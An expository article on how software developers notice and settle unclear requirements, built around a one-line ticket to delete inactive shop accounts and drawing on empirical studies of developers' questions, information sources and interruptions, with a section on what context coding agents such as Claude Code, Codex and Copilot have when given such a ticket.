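# How software developers resolve unclear requirements, and what coding agents lack

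## What an unclear requirement is and how a team settles it

A software requirement is a statement of what a program must do, or of a limit it must work within. Somebody puts a client's or manager's need into words, and a programmer turns the words into code. The words seldom cover every decision the programmer has to make. Programmers fill the gaps by reading existing code and old documents, by guessing, and often by asking colleagues. They correct some of the guesses later. Companies now give much of this work to coding agents, which are programs built around a language model, and an agent gets the same incomplete instructions that a person would.

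A *specification* is whatever the programmer can learn the intended behaviour from. It can be a formal document, a ticket (an entry in the team's task list), a conversation, or a test the program must pass. A *specification gap* is a point that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory in the specification, so someone must settle it before the code can be right.

These three kinds of gap correspond to three qualities that requirements should have according to professional guidance. INCOSE, an international body of systems engineers, describes them in its *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023). A requirement is unambiguous if it "can be interpreted in only one way by all intended audiences", and complete if it sufficiently describes the capability or constraint. A set of requirements is consistent only if its members do not conflict. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025), a paper on common misunderstandings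 about requirements, argues that requirements for software in real-world use are inherently incomplete because they keep changing as the software does. On this view, a requirements document needs only to be complete enough for the people concerned to accept it as the place where they look up answers. The paper also defends leaving contradictions in place for a while, before anyone commits to an agreed version. Gaps are therefore normal in a specification and do not prove that its writer was careless.

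*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three kinds to build test problems for coding agents. A request to count "quick pit stops" without giving a number of seconds lacks a value. A request to filter for countries in the Middle East is ambiguous, because people differ on which countries to include. A request for statistics about northern California schools that then names schools in southern California contradicts itself. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) notes that an older benchmark, HumanEvalComm, has the same division under the names incompleteness, ambiguity and inconsistency. The border between missing and ambiguous is not sharp ("quick" could also be called ambiguous), but the label matters little, since somebody has to supply the answer either way. Whoever settles a contradiction also needs the authority to drop or amend one of the two statements.

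### One ticket and its gaps

Suppose the product manager of an online shop files a one-sentence ticket that looks ready to build: "Delete accounts that have been inactive for a year."

"Inactive" could mean either that the customer has not logged in or that the customer has not bought anything. Someone whose coffee subscription renews automatically may pay every month without logging in for years, and so be inactive only on the first reading. Someone who logs in every week to look at a wish list but buys nothing is inactive only on the second. The two groups can also differ greatly in size. When the French data-protection authority inspected the retailer Brico Privé, it found that the company still held data on more than 16,000 customers who had placed no order for five years, and on more than 130,000 people who had not logged in for five years, according to the summary by Enforcement Tracker,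 a database of fines. The second figure may include people who opened an account and never bought anything, but the two readings differ on exactly that sort of account.

"Delete" is ambiguous as well. The program could mark an account as deleted, which hides it and lets the shop restore it later, or it could erase the data for good.

A colleague in finance knows that the shop must keep some closed accounts, for example because an auditor may ask about them. Nobody logs in to a closed account or buys anything with it, so after a year it counts as inactive on either reading. A developer could therefore interpret "inactive" correctly and still delete accounts the shop has to keep. The ticket is missing an exception for these accounts. Once the colleague speaks up, the team has two contradictory requirements, because a manager wants the accounts deleted and finance wants them kept.

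*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps in a second way, by what the missing information is about. It may concern the goal (the final state the user wants), the context (which things and data the task involves) or the constraints (what the program must leave alone or may do only with permission). The ticket has one gap of each kind. Whether deletion should be reversible or permanent concerns the goal, the meaning of "inactive" concerns the context, and the finance rule is a constraint. The constraint is the easiest to miss because the job can run to the end and appear finished without it.

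### What the code, the records and the people can settle

The developer can settle a fair amount by searching the code. She will learn whether the shop stores login dates. If it stores only orders, nobody can apply the login reading until the shop has recorded login dates for a year. She will also see how the shop deletes other things. If every existing deletion marks the record and a second program erases marked records after thirty days, she can fairly infer that this deletion should work the same way, and a team might reasonably treat the question as closed. But if the database holds both login dates and order dates, the code leaves both readings open, because it shows what the software does now and the ticket asks for something new.

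Existing code can also mislead developers. CALOGA, a French data broker, kept data on "active" prospects for twelve months after their last action, and counted opening an email as an action. CNIL's *Data brokers*, a notice from the French data-protection authority, explains that opening an email could not by itself count as contact, because a person who opened one even by accident prolonged the storage of their own data, potentially without limit. A developer who took her definition of "inactive" from a program with that rule would have copied the mistake.

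A written record might answer questions that the code leaves open. Google's published policy on inactive accounts, for example, treats an account as inactive after two years without use, and counts reading an email or running a search while signed in as use. An account that holds a gift-card balance or has bought a digital item, such as a book, counts as active however long its owner stays away. Google also sends notices before it deletes anything. If the shop had a document like this, the developer would find her answer about logins and purchases, along with answers to questions she had probably not thought of, such as what happens to unspent gift cards. Old tickets and design documents may also hold the *design rationale*, the reasons why people built the software one way and not another. A note that the shop no longer erases accounts immediately because customers kept asking for them back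 would help her interpret "delete".

Only a person can settle some of it. In the example, nobody has written down the finance rule or the purpose of the ticket, and the purpose decides what counts as deletion. Marking the record as deleted is enough if the manager wants a shorter mailing list, but not if she wants to keep a promise about privacy, because all the personal data stays in place. The finance colleague's answer will also raise new questions. "Keep some closed accounts" leaves open which accounts, which of their data, and for how long. The CNPD, Luxembourg's data-protection authority, recognises an archiving phase in which a company retains a customer's personal data after the account closes, but that does not permit keeping everything. The European Data Protection Board (2025) published a French decision on a website that had set a ten-year retention period for its paying customers'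 data, and the official in charge of the case noted that keeping all account data for so long did not appear justified.

### Specification errors and ordinary bugs

An *assumption* is an interpretation or value that a programmer uses to fill a gap in the requirements without confirming it. It may well be right, but if it is wrong, the result is a *specification error*, which is code that does what the programmer intended but not what the client or manager wanted.

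When code has an ordinary bug, it doesn't do what its author intended. Suppose the developer takes "inactive" to mean "no login for a year" but writes the date comparison backwards, so the program deletes everyone who has logged in recently. Her own tests will probably expose the bug, because she knows what she meant. Now suppose she writes the comparison correctly, but the manager meant "no purchase for a year". The program does what she intended, and her tests pass because she wrote them from the same assumption as the code. But the program deletes the coffee subscriber's account at once and keeps the weekly visitor's for as long as he keeps visiting.

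INCOSE sums up verification as "Did we build it right?" and validation as "Did we build the right thing?" Verification compares the product with its written requirements, while validation compares it with what people needed. If the gap is in the written requirement, verification can miss the specification error no matter how much of it the team does.

### The steps from noticing to release

Someone has to notice the gap before the team can settle it. A developer who has only worked on shops where activity meant logins may read the ticket and see nothing to ask about. She has then made an assumption without knowing it, and the team won't take any of the steps that would correct it before she writes the code. Careful reading at the start doesn't reveal every gap either. Trinh and colleagues design their problems so that gaps appear during the work, as they do for engineers. In the shop example,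 the developer might think of the coffee subscriber only when she writes the database query and finds a table of subscriptions.

Once she has noticed the gap, she can search written records, such as code history, tickets, documents and chat, for the answer. This is called *retrieval*. If it fails, she has to choose someone to ask. The product manager is the obvious person to ask about "inactive" and "delete". The finance colleague is much harder to find, because nothing in the ticket points towards finance.

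She then asks a *clarifying question*, which is a question meant to close a specification gap. The wording matters. The manager will probably say yes if she asks whether the ticket is correct, but will have to choose if she asks whether a subscriber who pays every month but never logs in counts as inactive. Stopping work to ask someone who can settle the gap is called *escalation*. She could also ask and keep working under an assumption in the meantime, which takes less time than stopping if the assumption is right and more if it is wrong.

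The answer may show that her assumption was wrong, and she then has to revise everything she based on it, including the query, the tests and perhaps the email that warns customers. The answer can also raise a new question, so that she has to check the records again or ask another colleague.

Others may still catch what she missed. A colleague reviews the code before it is added to the product. The client or manager may run an *acceptance test*, which checks whether the delivered software does what the client required. The *overturn rate* is the share of assumptions that turn out wrong when checked by an answer, a test or a user. The *escape rate* is the share of wrong assumptions that pass review and testing and reach released software.

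Atlassian (2022), which makes software for teams, described in its review of an outage how a misunderstanding about a deletion passed every check. The company wanted to remove an outdated app from its customers' sites. The team requesting the deletion and the team carrying it out misunderstood each other, so the script received identifiers for whole sites instead of for the app. The interface accepted both kinds without warning. Reviewers had checked which interface the script called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. The test environment did not contain those identifiers, so a trial there could not have revealed the mistake. The first live run, on 30 sites, went well because its identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding. In the next run the script, working as written, deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes, and some customers waited up to 14 days to get theirs back. Atlassian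 then committed to making deletions reversible at first across all its systems.

### What a coding agent starts with

A *coding agent* is a language model that reads, edits and runs code through tools, with little step-by-step direction. Willison's *How coding agents work* explains how one is built. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it a list of tools, runs each tool call the model writes, and returns the result so the model can write the next call. The model keeps no memory between responses, so the harness must send it the conversation again each time.

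A coding agent starts a task with the user's request, general instructions from its maker, and access to the project. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that Claude Code can access the project's files, the command line, the recent history of changes, and a file where the team can write standing instructions. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends that a request include the goal, the context, the constraints, and what must be true when the work is done. The deletion ticket includes little more than a rough goal.

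A team can also hand the ticket over as it is, for example by assigning it to the Copilot agent on GitHub. The agent receives the title, the description, the existing comments and any added instructions, but not later comments on the ticket. If the finance colleague adds her warning there an hour later, the agent will continue without it unless someone repeats it on the pull request, the proposed change that the agent submits for human review.

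The agent's tools let it search and edit files, run programs and tests, and look things up on the web. It can also ask the user questions. Claude Code has a tool for this, and Codex has a planning mode in which it can ask clarifying questions before it writes any code. So an agent has some way to take each step a developer takes, though it can usually ask only the person who gave it the task.

A coding agent doesn't hear hallway conversations and wasn't in the meeting where the manager explained why old accounts had become a problem. It can read design documents or chat messages held in other services if someone connects them, which Anthropic supports through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. It remembers little of earlier projects. Each new Claude Code session starts without the earlier conversations, although the agent can save notes for itself. The first 200 lines or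 25 kilobytes of those notes, whichever comes first, load at the start of the next session. OpenAI has an optional feature, Chronicle, that builds memories from recent screen content. Even within one long session, the harness condenses older material to make room, and detailed early instructions may be lost.

An agent given the deletion ticket can find the login dates, the order dates and the shop's usual way of deleting. It will learn of the finance rule only if somebody has written it down where the agent can search, or if the agent asks and the question reaches someone who knows. A wrong guess may also be hard to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the old code, but it cannot restore accounts erased from a database.

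## What developers ask and where the answers come from

The developer with the deletion ticket needed the code, old records and a colleague in finance to work out what the ticket left unclear. Researchers have counted how often real developers turn to each of these sources. For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) watched 17 developers at Microsoft for about 90 minutes each and noted what they wanted to know, where they looked and whether they found it.

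One observer sat with each developer and took notes by hand, recording the time of each event to the minute. The observers asked the developers to treat them as newcomers to the team, and most of the developers explained their work aloud without prompting. Ko and colleagues then went through the notes, picked out every search for information, and sorted the searches into 21 types of question. Some types concern the code a developer is writing, such as how to use an existing function. Others concern bugs, the design of the program, or what colleagues have been doing. Developers either found an answer, put the search off, or gave up, though a few searches were still going when the session ended.

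In *The Next IDE*, a talk about programming tools, Venolia (2010) tabulated the sources for 20 of the 21 types. The table has 302 entries, roughly one per search. Colleagues were the most common source, with 83 entries (27%), about twice as many as programming tools, which came next with 42. Developers relied on their own heads in 30 cases and on bug reports in another 30. The debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that a developer can inspect it, had 24 entries. Code and documents had 22 each, email 21, specifications 16, logs 9 and instant messages 3. If every email and instant message came from a colleague, people supplied 35% of the answers or attempted answers, compared with 5% from written specifications.

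The missing type is "Did I make any mistakes in my new code?" Developers mostly answered that by thinking it through, with some help from debuggers and tests, so including it would lower the colleagues' share somewhat.

Venolia also listed the seven questions that most often went unanswered:

| Question | Entries in the source table | Searches put off or abandoned | Longest search observed |
|---|---|---|---|
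| What code caused this program state? | 31 | 61% | 21 min |
| Why was the code implemented this way? | 19 | 44% | 21 min |
| In what situations does this failure occur? | 27 | 41% | 49 min |
| What code could have caused this behavior? | 22 | 36% | 17 min |
| How have the resources I depend on changed? | 25 | 24% | 9 min |
| What is the program supposed to do? | 28 | 15% | 21 min |
| What have my coworkers been doing? | 43 | 14% | 11 min |

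A developer who sees a wrong value in a running program wants to know which code produced it. The answer is in the program, and she can find it if she can reproduce the failure and pause the program at the right line. But many things could have produced the value, and each guess takes time to check. Developers often stopped searching when it no longer seemed worth the effort.

The 44% for the reasons behind code understates how hard that question was to answer. Venolia's slides show one mark per search, with 18 for this question. Five searches ended with an answer, eight ended without one, and five were still going when the observer left. Developers got a reason in only 28% of these searches, compared with 35% (11 of 31) for program state.

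Developers did much better when they asked what the program was supposed to do, the question closest to a specification gap. Seven of the 17 developers asked it at least once during their session, and 23 of their 27 searches ended with an answer. Some answers were obvious without a specification, such as that a program shouldn't crash in ordinary use. In other cases, the team had written down its decision. For example, one developer checked the specification to see which languages a certain key should appear in.

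The reasons behind code matter for specification gaps too. When a developer finds an odd value, she has to work out whether the original designer chose to ignore it or never thought of it, because the code looks the same either way.

### Why design questions went to colleagues

Ko and colleagues count four types of question as design questions: what the program should do, why someone wrote the code that way, what a piece of code is for, and what a change would affect. These make up 74 of the 302 entries, about a quarter. Apart from keeping up with each other's work, developers consulted colleagues mostly about design and bugs.

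The main reason is that in most cases, as Ko and colleagues found, the design knowledge existed only in somebody's head. For example, one developer shouted across the hall to ask whether the letter B was allowed in a licence key.

Developers wrote down some of the knowledge, but spread it across design documents, bug reports, personal notebooks and whiteboards. Email threads and code comments sometimes contained the reasons for a decision, but only the people on a thread could read it, and developers hesitated to write comments because adding one meant submitting a change to the code. Developers rarely searched any of these places because they expected to find something wrong or out of date.

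Two of the developers did have useful design documents. One had a user interface prototype, and the other had a formal grammar for a parser, the part of a program that breaks its input into pieces. The documents answered some of their questions, but the developers still asked colleagues when they doubted a document's accuracy.

A specification can also record a decision without the reason for it. One developer described long design meetings that ended in agreement, but said "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that". This fits the numbers above, since developers could usually find out what the program should do but seldom why.

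Several participants also liked settling design matters face to face. They found it pleasant and quick, and it avoided writing documentation that might go out of date before anyone read it. This is reasonable for a team in one building, but it leaves little for a newcomer or a coding agent to search later.

When asking other people, developers struggled to describe a complicated situation inside a running program in words or diagrams, and some had to stop work because the only person who knew the answer was away. But searches that involved people were no more likely to end in a delay than searches in documents or tools, and they took no longer.

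The counts come from one company in one period, years before AI assistants, and from people who worked close to their colleagues. Many of the teams were fixing bugs, which probably raised the number of questions about failures and lowered the number about new requirements. A team building something new might ask more often what the program should do. One person sorted all the notes into types. Ko and colleagues trust the orders of magnitude, and the percentages are no more reliable than that. The percentage for reasons is based on 18 searches.

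The observers also did not check whether the answers were right. A search counted as successful once the developer had an answer, even if a colleague had confidently given a wrong one. In a separate survey, other Microsoft developers rated design knowledge among the information whose accuracy they doubted most. The observers could also log only the questions that developers had. If a developer reads "inactive" as "no login" without questioning it, there is no search to record. For the same reason, no catalogue of developers' questions can show how many gaps developers miss.

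### Questions about code and its history

*Asking and Answering Questions during a Programming Change Task* (Sillito, Murphy and De Volder, 2008) covers a narrower setting, and identifies 44 types of question that programmers ask while changing an existing program. The researchers observed nine programmers who were new to the code in an academic setting, and 16 programmers in industry.

Their four categories of questions follow the steps a programmer takes to understand unfamiliar code. The first is about finding a starting point, a piece of code related to the task. The second is about what connects to that code, such as the functions that call it. The third is about how a group of connected pieces works together. The fourth is about how several such groups relate to each other, or how a change to one would affect the rest.

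All 44 types concern the code base, so a programmer can in principle answer them by reading and running code. The list is more specific than the Microsoft list because Sillito and colleagues studied only change tasks, while Ko and colleagues also followed developers through meetings, bug reports and conversations.

Programmers sometimes make changes before finding the answer, even when it is in the code. A later study, *Asking and Answering Questions during a Programming Change Task in Pharo Language* (2014), looked at the same kind of work in a programming language where the code does not state what type of value each variable holds. Some participants made changes based on assumptions. The study links this partly to the missing type information and partly to the habit of writing tests first. A programmer with good tests may find it easier to try a guess than to investigate. Tests can reveal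 a wrong guess about how code behaves, but they will not reveal a misread requirement if they are based on the same misreading.

A team's records answer a different set of questions. Fritz and Murphy (2010), in *Developers' Questions and the Operators and Domains for Desired Answers*, list 78 questions from interviews with eleven professional developers, who wanted to ask them but lacked good tools for doing so. Many are about people and recent work, such as who is working on what, who changed a class last, which change broke the build, or whom to talk to about an unfamiliar package. (A class is a unit of code, and a build is the process that turns source code into a running program.)

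For each question, they worked out which kinds of record a tool would have to combine to find the answer. The records include source code, sets of changes, tickets, comments, wiki pages and test cases, and every question needs at least two kinds. For example, to find out why somebody changed a file, a tool can follow the link from the change to its ticket. For 72 of the 78 questions, the tool only has to match identifiers such as a ticket number or a file name. For the other six, it has to search for words in text, and for one of those it also has to match identifiers.

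Fritz and Murphy built a prototype that makes these links and gave it to 18 professional developers with eight of the questions. The developers answered 94% correctly and took 2.3 minutes per question on average. This suggests that some questions the Microsoft developers asked each other, especially about what colleagues had been doing, did not need a conversation.

Some of the 78 questions ask why, but none asks what the software should do. For the why questions, the tool finds the ticket or comment attached to a change, and the developer learns what somebody wrote there. If the ticket says "Delete accounts that have been inactive for a year", she learns that the deletion program exists because of that ticket, but not what "inactive" meant.

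In *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers (2010) surveyed 179 professional developers at Microsoft about the hard-to-answer questions they had recently asked about code, and sorted the replies into 94 distinct questions in 21 categories.

The largest category, with 42 reports, was the reasons behind code. Fifteen developers wanted to know why code wasn't written some other way, and 14 why it was written the way it was. Nine asked whether something was intentional, accidental or a hack, and four asked how it had ever worked. The next largest category, with 32 reports, covered what a piece of code was for and how it worked. Debugging had 26 reports.

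LaToza and Myers warn against reading these counts as frequencies. The developers wrote down what they remembered, which favours questions that had annoyed them, and they all worked for one company. No single question dominated, and the 42 reports are only about a ninth of the total. But questions about reasons ranked near the top both here and when researchers watched developers work, which is a quite different method. LaToza and Myers also found no research that addressed the questions about reasons, whereas research tools already existed for several of the debugging questions.

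The survey asked only about code, so a question like "what did the customer mean by this?" was unlikely to come up. But one developer reported asking whether the documentation or the code was wrong. This is the kind of contradiction described earlier, which can't be resolved by reading either one.

### Questions people put in writing

Developers also ask users and each other questions in writing. In *Information Needs in Bug Reports*, Breu, Premraj and colleagues (2010) randomly sampled 600 bug reports, half from Eclipse, a program for writing software, and half from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. They found 947 questions in the discussions and sorted 940 of them into eight categories.

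The largest category, with 240 questions, was about how to fix the bug, and another 176 questions were about finding its cause. Two other categories resemble specification gaps, and together they make up 27% of the questions. In 143 questions, someone asked for information missing from the report, such as the software version or the steps that led to the failure. In another 114, someone did not understand what the report meant. These ranged from "Do you mean in the 'browser' tab?" to plain requests to explain the problem. Only five questions were about whether a behaviour was a bug or an intended feature.

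Of all questions, 68% received a response. The rate was 79% for questions about corrections, which mostly concern other developers, and about 63% for missing information and clarification. At Mozilla, half of the questions addressed to users were answered, compared with 72% of those addressed to developers. Eclipse users answered 69% of the questions put to them. Breu and colleagues counted any response at all, so the share of useful answers must be lower.

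Of the responses that came, 34% arrived within an hour and 79% within a day. But one question at Mozilla, about whether a bug was still an issue, got no reply for more than four years. In another Mozilla bug report, developers asked the reporter six questions and got no reply. Several months later, one of the developers assumed the problem had gone away and closed the report.

The timing of the questions shows that gaps keep appearing during the work. Developers and users asked only 36% of the questions within a day of the bug report. Requests for missing information tended to come early and questions about the fix later, but questions in every category came up throughout the life of a report. A more complete bug report would have prevented some of the early questions, but not questions about a fix that nobody had yet proposed.

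Code review produces another written record. *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2018) examines 900 discussions that began with a reviewer's question, 300 each from three open-source projects: OpenStack, which runs cloud computing services; the Android operating system; and Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces. The most common question by far was whether an alternative to the submitted code would work. Questions to confirm that the reviewer had understood the change came second, and questions about the reasons for it came third.

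*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, a study of teams at Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, likewise found that understanding the change was the key part of reviewing it, and that developers' tools did not support most of the ways they reached that understanding. Reviewers can see what the code does, but they may have to ask what it was meant to do before they can judge it.

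About 18% of the discussions in the open-source projects had no reply, but fewer were ignored, because authors often made the change a reviewer suggested without replying. When someone did reply, the median wait was under seven hours for almost every type of question.

Pascarella and colleagues also discussed their results with three developers at a software consultancy, who disagreed on one point, saying that in their experience questions about what a change meant were not common in reviews. One explained that if he doesn't understand something, he walks over to the colleague who wrote it, because they work in the same office at the same hours. Counts from written discussions therefore miss many of the questions that teams sharing an office ask in person.

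Few of these catalogues cover the period before anyone writes code, when requirements questions should be most common. Pascarella and colleagues cite an exception, in which Herbsleb and others recorded the questions asked in design meetings at three organizations. Most concerned the requirements, above all what the software was supposed to do. At Microsoft, where many teams were fixing bugs, that same question accounted for 9% of the entries. The stage of the work probably explains much of the difference, so the mix of questions in one study is a poor guide to what a team at another stage will ask.

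### What open-source developers do with vague requests

Two studies from 2025 both look at feature requests from the public trackers of Signal, a messaging app, and Mastodon, a social network. These requests come closest to the deletion ticket, because the developer starts with a short text from someone else and no code to explain it.

*Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 randomly chosen requests. Two annotators marked each ambiguous or missing point and wrote a question that would clear it up. They found at least one such point in 34 requests, of which 12 were only ambiguous, 12 were only incomplete, and 10 were both.

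One user asked Signal's developers to let people delete "contact keys", the codes that identify a person's contacts. After mentioning friends who had changed their number, the user wrote "Let us long press them for deleting". "Them" could grammatically mean the friends or the keys, but most developers would correctly assume the keys without noticing the ambiguity. The annotators' count therefore includes gaps that developers can resolve immediately with common sense. The annotators also agreed only moderately with each other about what counted as a gap.

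Developers asked for clarification in 11 of the 50 discussions. Of the 50 requests, 34 were unclear, so developers asked nothing about at least 23 of those. When they did ask, they wanted to know what the user was trying to achieve or whether the feature suited the project. They rarely asked about technical details, and almost nobody discussed where the feature would appear on the screen.

In some of those cases, the developers had no need to guess what the user meant because they had decided not to build the request. They closed seven requests as duplicates, four because the app could already do what the user wanted, and three over privacy or legal concerns. Sometimes another user supplied the missing information. Developers may have guessed wrong on the requests they built without asking, but the study does not report how many of those came out wrong.

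The companion study, *Demystifying Feature Requests* (K C, Ghandiparsi and colleagues, 2025), annotated 100 requests from the same two projects and found gaps in 75 of them. Missing information affected 57 requests, many more than any single kind of ambiguity did. The researchers also interviewed seven contributors to Signal's Android app, who all said that they first ask clarifying questions when a request is unclear.

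That is hard to reconcile with the trackers, where most unclear requests got no question. The seven interviewees volunteered from a pool of 510 contributors with usable email addresses, and people who agree to an interview about unclear requests may care about them more than most. They were also describing requests they would have to build, while the trackers include many that nobody meant to build. And people tend to describe their habits as better than they are. The trackers therefore deserve more weight than the interviews as evidence of how often a user's vague request leads to a public question.

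Seven of the 50 requests followed a structured template. K C and colleagues found that these requests were clear about their purpose and needed little clarification. The template may not be the only reason, because users who take the trouble to fill one in may write better requests anyway.

### Sorting the questions

The questions in these catalogues can go into the same three groups as the gaps in the deletion ticket: those developers can answer from the code, those they may be able to answer from records, and those that need a person to answer them, including questions about decisions that nobody has made yet.

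The difficulty of a question depends on more than where its answer is. The Microsoft developers most often failed to answer questions about program state, even though the answers were in the running program. More time, or a tool that quickly tries many explanations, can help with such questions, but not with a question about an unwritten finance rule.

A question can also move from one group to another. A developer who wants to know why a piece of code was written can find the answer in the records if someone explained it in a ticket, and otherwise has to ask the person who wrote it. If that person has left and told nobody, the reason is lost, and the developer needs someone with the authority to decide whether to keep the old behaviour.

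The table groups typical questions from the catalogues, and a few from the deletion ticket, by the source a developer would sensibly try first.

| Where to look first | Question | When that source is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Code | How do I use this function? | The rules for using it are known only to its author |
| Code | What calls this code, and what does it depend on? | Another team or an outside customer relies on it |
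| Code | What caused this program state? | The developer cannot make the failure happen again |
| Code | Does the shop store login dates? | The dates exist, but nobody knows whether they are reliable |
| Records | Who changed this code, and for which ticket? | The change has no link to a ticket |
| Records | In what situations does this failure occur? | The bug report leaves out a step, so the developer has to ask the reporter |
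| Records | Why did someone build it this way? | The ticket gives the decision without the reason |
| Records | What did the team agree the program should do here? | The document is out of date, or the code contradicts it |
| A person | What did the manager mean by "inactive"? | The manager has not thought about customers who pay but never log in |
| A person | Is the documentation wrong, or is the code wrong? | The person who answers has no authority to change either |
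| A person | Is this problem worth fixing? | The answer depends on plans that another team has not settled |
| A person | Which closed accounts must the shop keep, and for how long? | The developer does not know that finance has a rule, so she never asks |

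## How developers choose whom to ask, and what asking costs

A developer who needs a colleague's answer first has to work out which colleague has it. Developers often use the check-in log, a history of who changed each file in a code base, to judge who understands a piece of code. This can mislead them, because the last person to change a file may only have renamed something in it, and the person who designed it may have left the company.

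For other questions, job roles help developers choose whom to ask. *Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) reports two surveys of Microsoft developers, with 104 and 176 replies, and eleven interviews. Program managers there wrote the feature specifications, so a developer who wondered what a feature should do could start with the program manager. It was harder to know whom to ask about existing code. In the first survey, 39% said that finding the right person to talk to about a piece of code was a serious problem for them, and 50% said the same about understanding who "owns" it, meaning who is responsible for changing it.

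Those figures seem to clash with the second survey, in which 77% saw a clear boundary between their own code and their teammates' code, and 92% saw one between their team's code and everyone else's. The developers probably knew where their own code ended but not who was responsible for the code beyond it. Some teams kept written records of ownership, but these were often out of date and developers distrusted them.

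Almost every team had what LaToza and colleagues call a team historian, the person others asked about the code. Often this was the lead developer, who had worked on the code the longest. Teams often also had the historian mentor new members.

If the first person a developer asks doesn't know the answer, the developer asks someone else. Microsoft developers would walk down the hall to a teammate who might know the answer, or might only know who else to ask. McDonald and Ackerman (1998) studied this kind of search for five months at a medium-sized software firm. They found that people narrowed down the possible sources in several rounds, trying to keep the number small while still having a good chance of getting the expertise they needed.

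Suppose the developer with the deletion ticket asks her team's historian about old accounts. He has never heard of the finance rule, but he remembers an auditor asking for records of closed accounts, so he sends her to finance. He makes that connection only because her question was broad. If she had asked which table stores the login dates, he would have named the table without mentioning the auditor.

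### Accessibility, quality and trust

*Collaborative Information Seeking and Expertise Seeking* (Hertzum, 2017) reviews 72 studies of how people choose whom to ask for information. Many of the studies concern engineers, but some concern other groups, such as theatre artists and home buyers. About half of the 72 studies compare ease of access with quality. Taken together, they contradict an influential 1968 study, which found that people pick the source that is easiest to reach even if a better one exists. One of them found that access and quality mattered equally, and another that quality mattered more. A later proposal is that people look for a source who is good enough on both.

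Distance affects how often people talk. In a 1977 book on research and development organisations, Thomas Allen found that the chance of one person consulting another fell quickly over the first 30 metres between them, then levelled off. His data predate email and chat. A 1983 study found that people chose a source mainly by how useful its information was, while distance mainly affected the channel they used to reach it.

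A developer who doesn't know the answer can't easily judge its quality, so she has to decide whom to trust. Hertzum's earlier studies of software engineers found that trust was important in their choice of sources, and that they often wanted practical experience or commitment from a colleague more than information. Commitment matters a great deal for requirements. A developer who asks whether she may delete an account wants to know the rule, but she also wants someone with authority over the accounts to stand behind the answer. The historian can't give her that permission, even if he describes the rule correctly.

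How well the two people know each other also matters. In a 1999 study that the review describes, projects finished sooner with close contacts when the information was complex, and with looser contacts when it was simple. A suggested explanation is that close relationships take more effort to maintain, and only complex information justifies that effort. By this reasoning, the developer could get a retention period from a stranger in finance, but would have more trouble getting an explanation of which parts of a customer's record the shop must keep and why.

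The research on choosing sources has two gaps that matter for unclear requirements. Most of it assumes that somebody knows the answer, though the manager may never have thought about customers who pay but don't log in. Only 10 of the 72 studies look at how people realise they need information.

### What a colleague adds to an answer

One developer whom LaToza and colleagues interviewed described a bug that led him to consult two coworkers. A web page was failing with an internal error, and he traced the cause through several parts of the program until he reached code that he didn't understand and wasn't responsible for. He knew that another developer was working on a feature that touched this code, so he went to that developer's office and asked about the reasons behind it. He made a change based on the explanation, but it didn't work.

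When he came back, she told him the behaviour causing the problem was related to code a third developer was working on. They went to see the third developer. The three discussed how the program should behave, and the third developer took over the bug.

The first developer initially asked why the code was written as it was and assumed that he should fix it. After the conversations, the question was what the program should do, and the work had moved to someone better placed to do it. His colleague could name that person only after the first answer had failed. The story is a single recollection, and LaToza and colleagues warn that it may not be typical or completely accurate.

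Another developer in the same interviews was writing a small piece of functionality when a program manager suggested that he talk to a second developer, who turned out to be building the same thing for a different purpose. The first developer had not asked whether anyone else was working on it, and had no reason to. This is again one person's account, but it shows how a colleague can supply a fact that a developer didn't know he needed.

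It is hard to say how often that happens. Hertzum cites two studies of engineers with very different results. In one, on 11% of the occasions when engineers got information, they had not looked for it. In the other, engineers spent 16% of their working hours on unrequested information and 1.2% on information they had asked for. The first figure is a share of occasions and the second is a share of time, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but neither measures how much of the unrequested information was useful.

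Colleagues sometimes reject the premise of a question. For example, the Signal and Mastodon developers closed requests for things the apps could already do, where neither yes nor no would have been the right answer.

Some of the benefit of asking a colleague comes just from explaining the problem. For *Theory of Troubleshooting*, Starr and Storey (2026) interviewed 27 professional developers about how they work out why a program behaves unexpectedly. Six of them praised "rubber ducking", which means explaining the problem aloud to a toy duck. One wrote draft emails to imaginary developers. Organising a problem for a listener who knows nothing about it can reveal the mistake. It may also help a developer notice that a ticket has two readings, but she would still need a colleague to tell her about an unwritten finance rule.

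### The cost to the colleague

When someone walks in with a question, the developer being asked has to stop work and later remember her goals, decisions and theories about the code. If she misremembers, she may introduce a bug. In the first Microsoft survey, 62% of developers said that frequently switching tasks because of requests from teammates or managers was a serious problem. Only understanding the reasons behind code ranked higher, at 66%. The 62% covers requests of every kind, so it overstates the problem that questions alone cause.

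Developers found ways to make interruptions less disruptive. Some closed their office doors, kept "office hours", or saved complicated work for quiet times of day. Some emailed a colleague ten minutes before asking a question so that she could write down where she was in her work. Everyone interviewed still thought interruptions were a valuable part of how their teams worked.

In *Collaboration, Information Seeking and Communication* (2011), Gonçalves, de Souza and González measured these interruptions at a large Brazilian software organisation. An observer followed 14 developers for about 51 hours in total and timed each activity. The developers spent 45% of the time working with other people, 40% working alone, and the rest on breaks and the like. Three quarters of the time with others was face to face, and only about 1% was by email.

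During the same hours, the developers spent 32% of their time seeking information. Around 40% of that time, or about 13% of all observed time, was spent on questions about how to implement something and about business rules (the client's policies that the software must follow).

On average, a developer worked for about three minutes before an interruption, which lasted about one minute. Gonçalves and colleagues also counted interruptions that developers started themselves, for example by opening a chat, so coworkers caused only some of them. Because each interruption was short, any large loss of time would have come mostly from getting back into the work afterwards, which the observer didn't time separately.

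One developer knew both the business rules and the technology particularly well, and colleagues kept interrupting him for help while he was trying to write database queries. In general, specialists, people who knew the customer's rules, and newcomers who were still learning spent the most time with others. The person best able to resolve a specification gap is therefore likely to be among the most frequently interrupted on the team.

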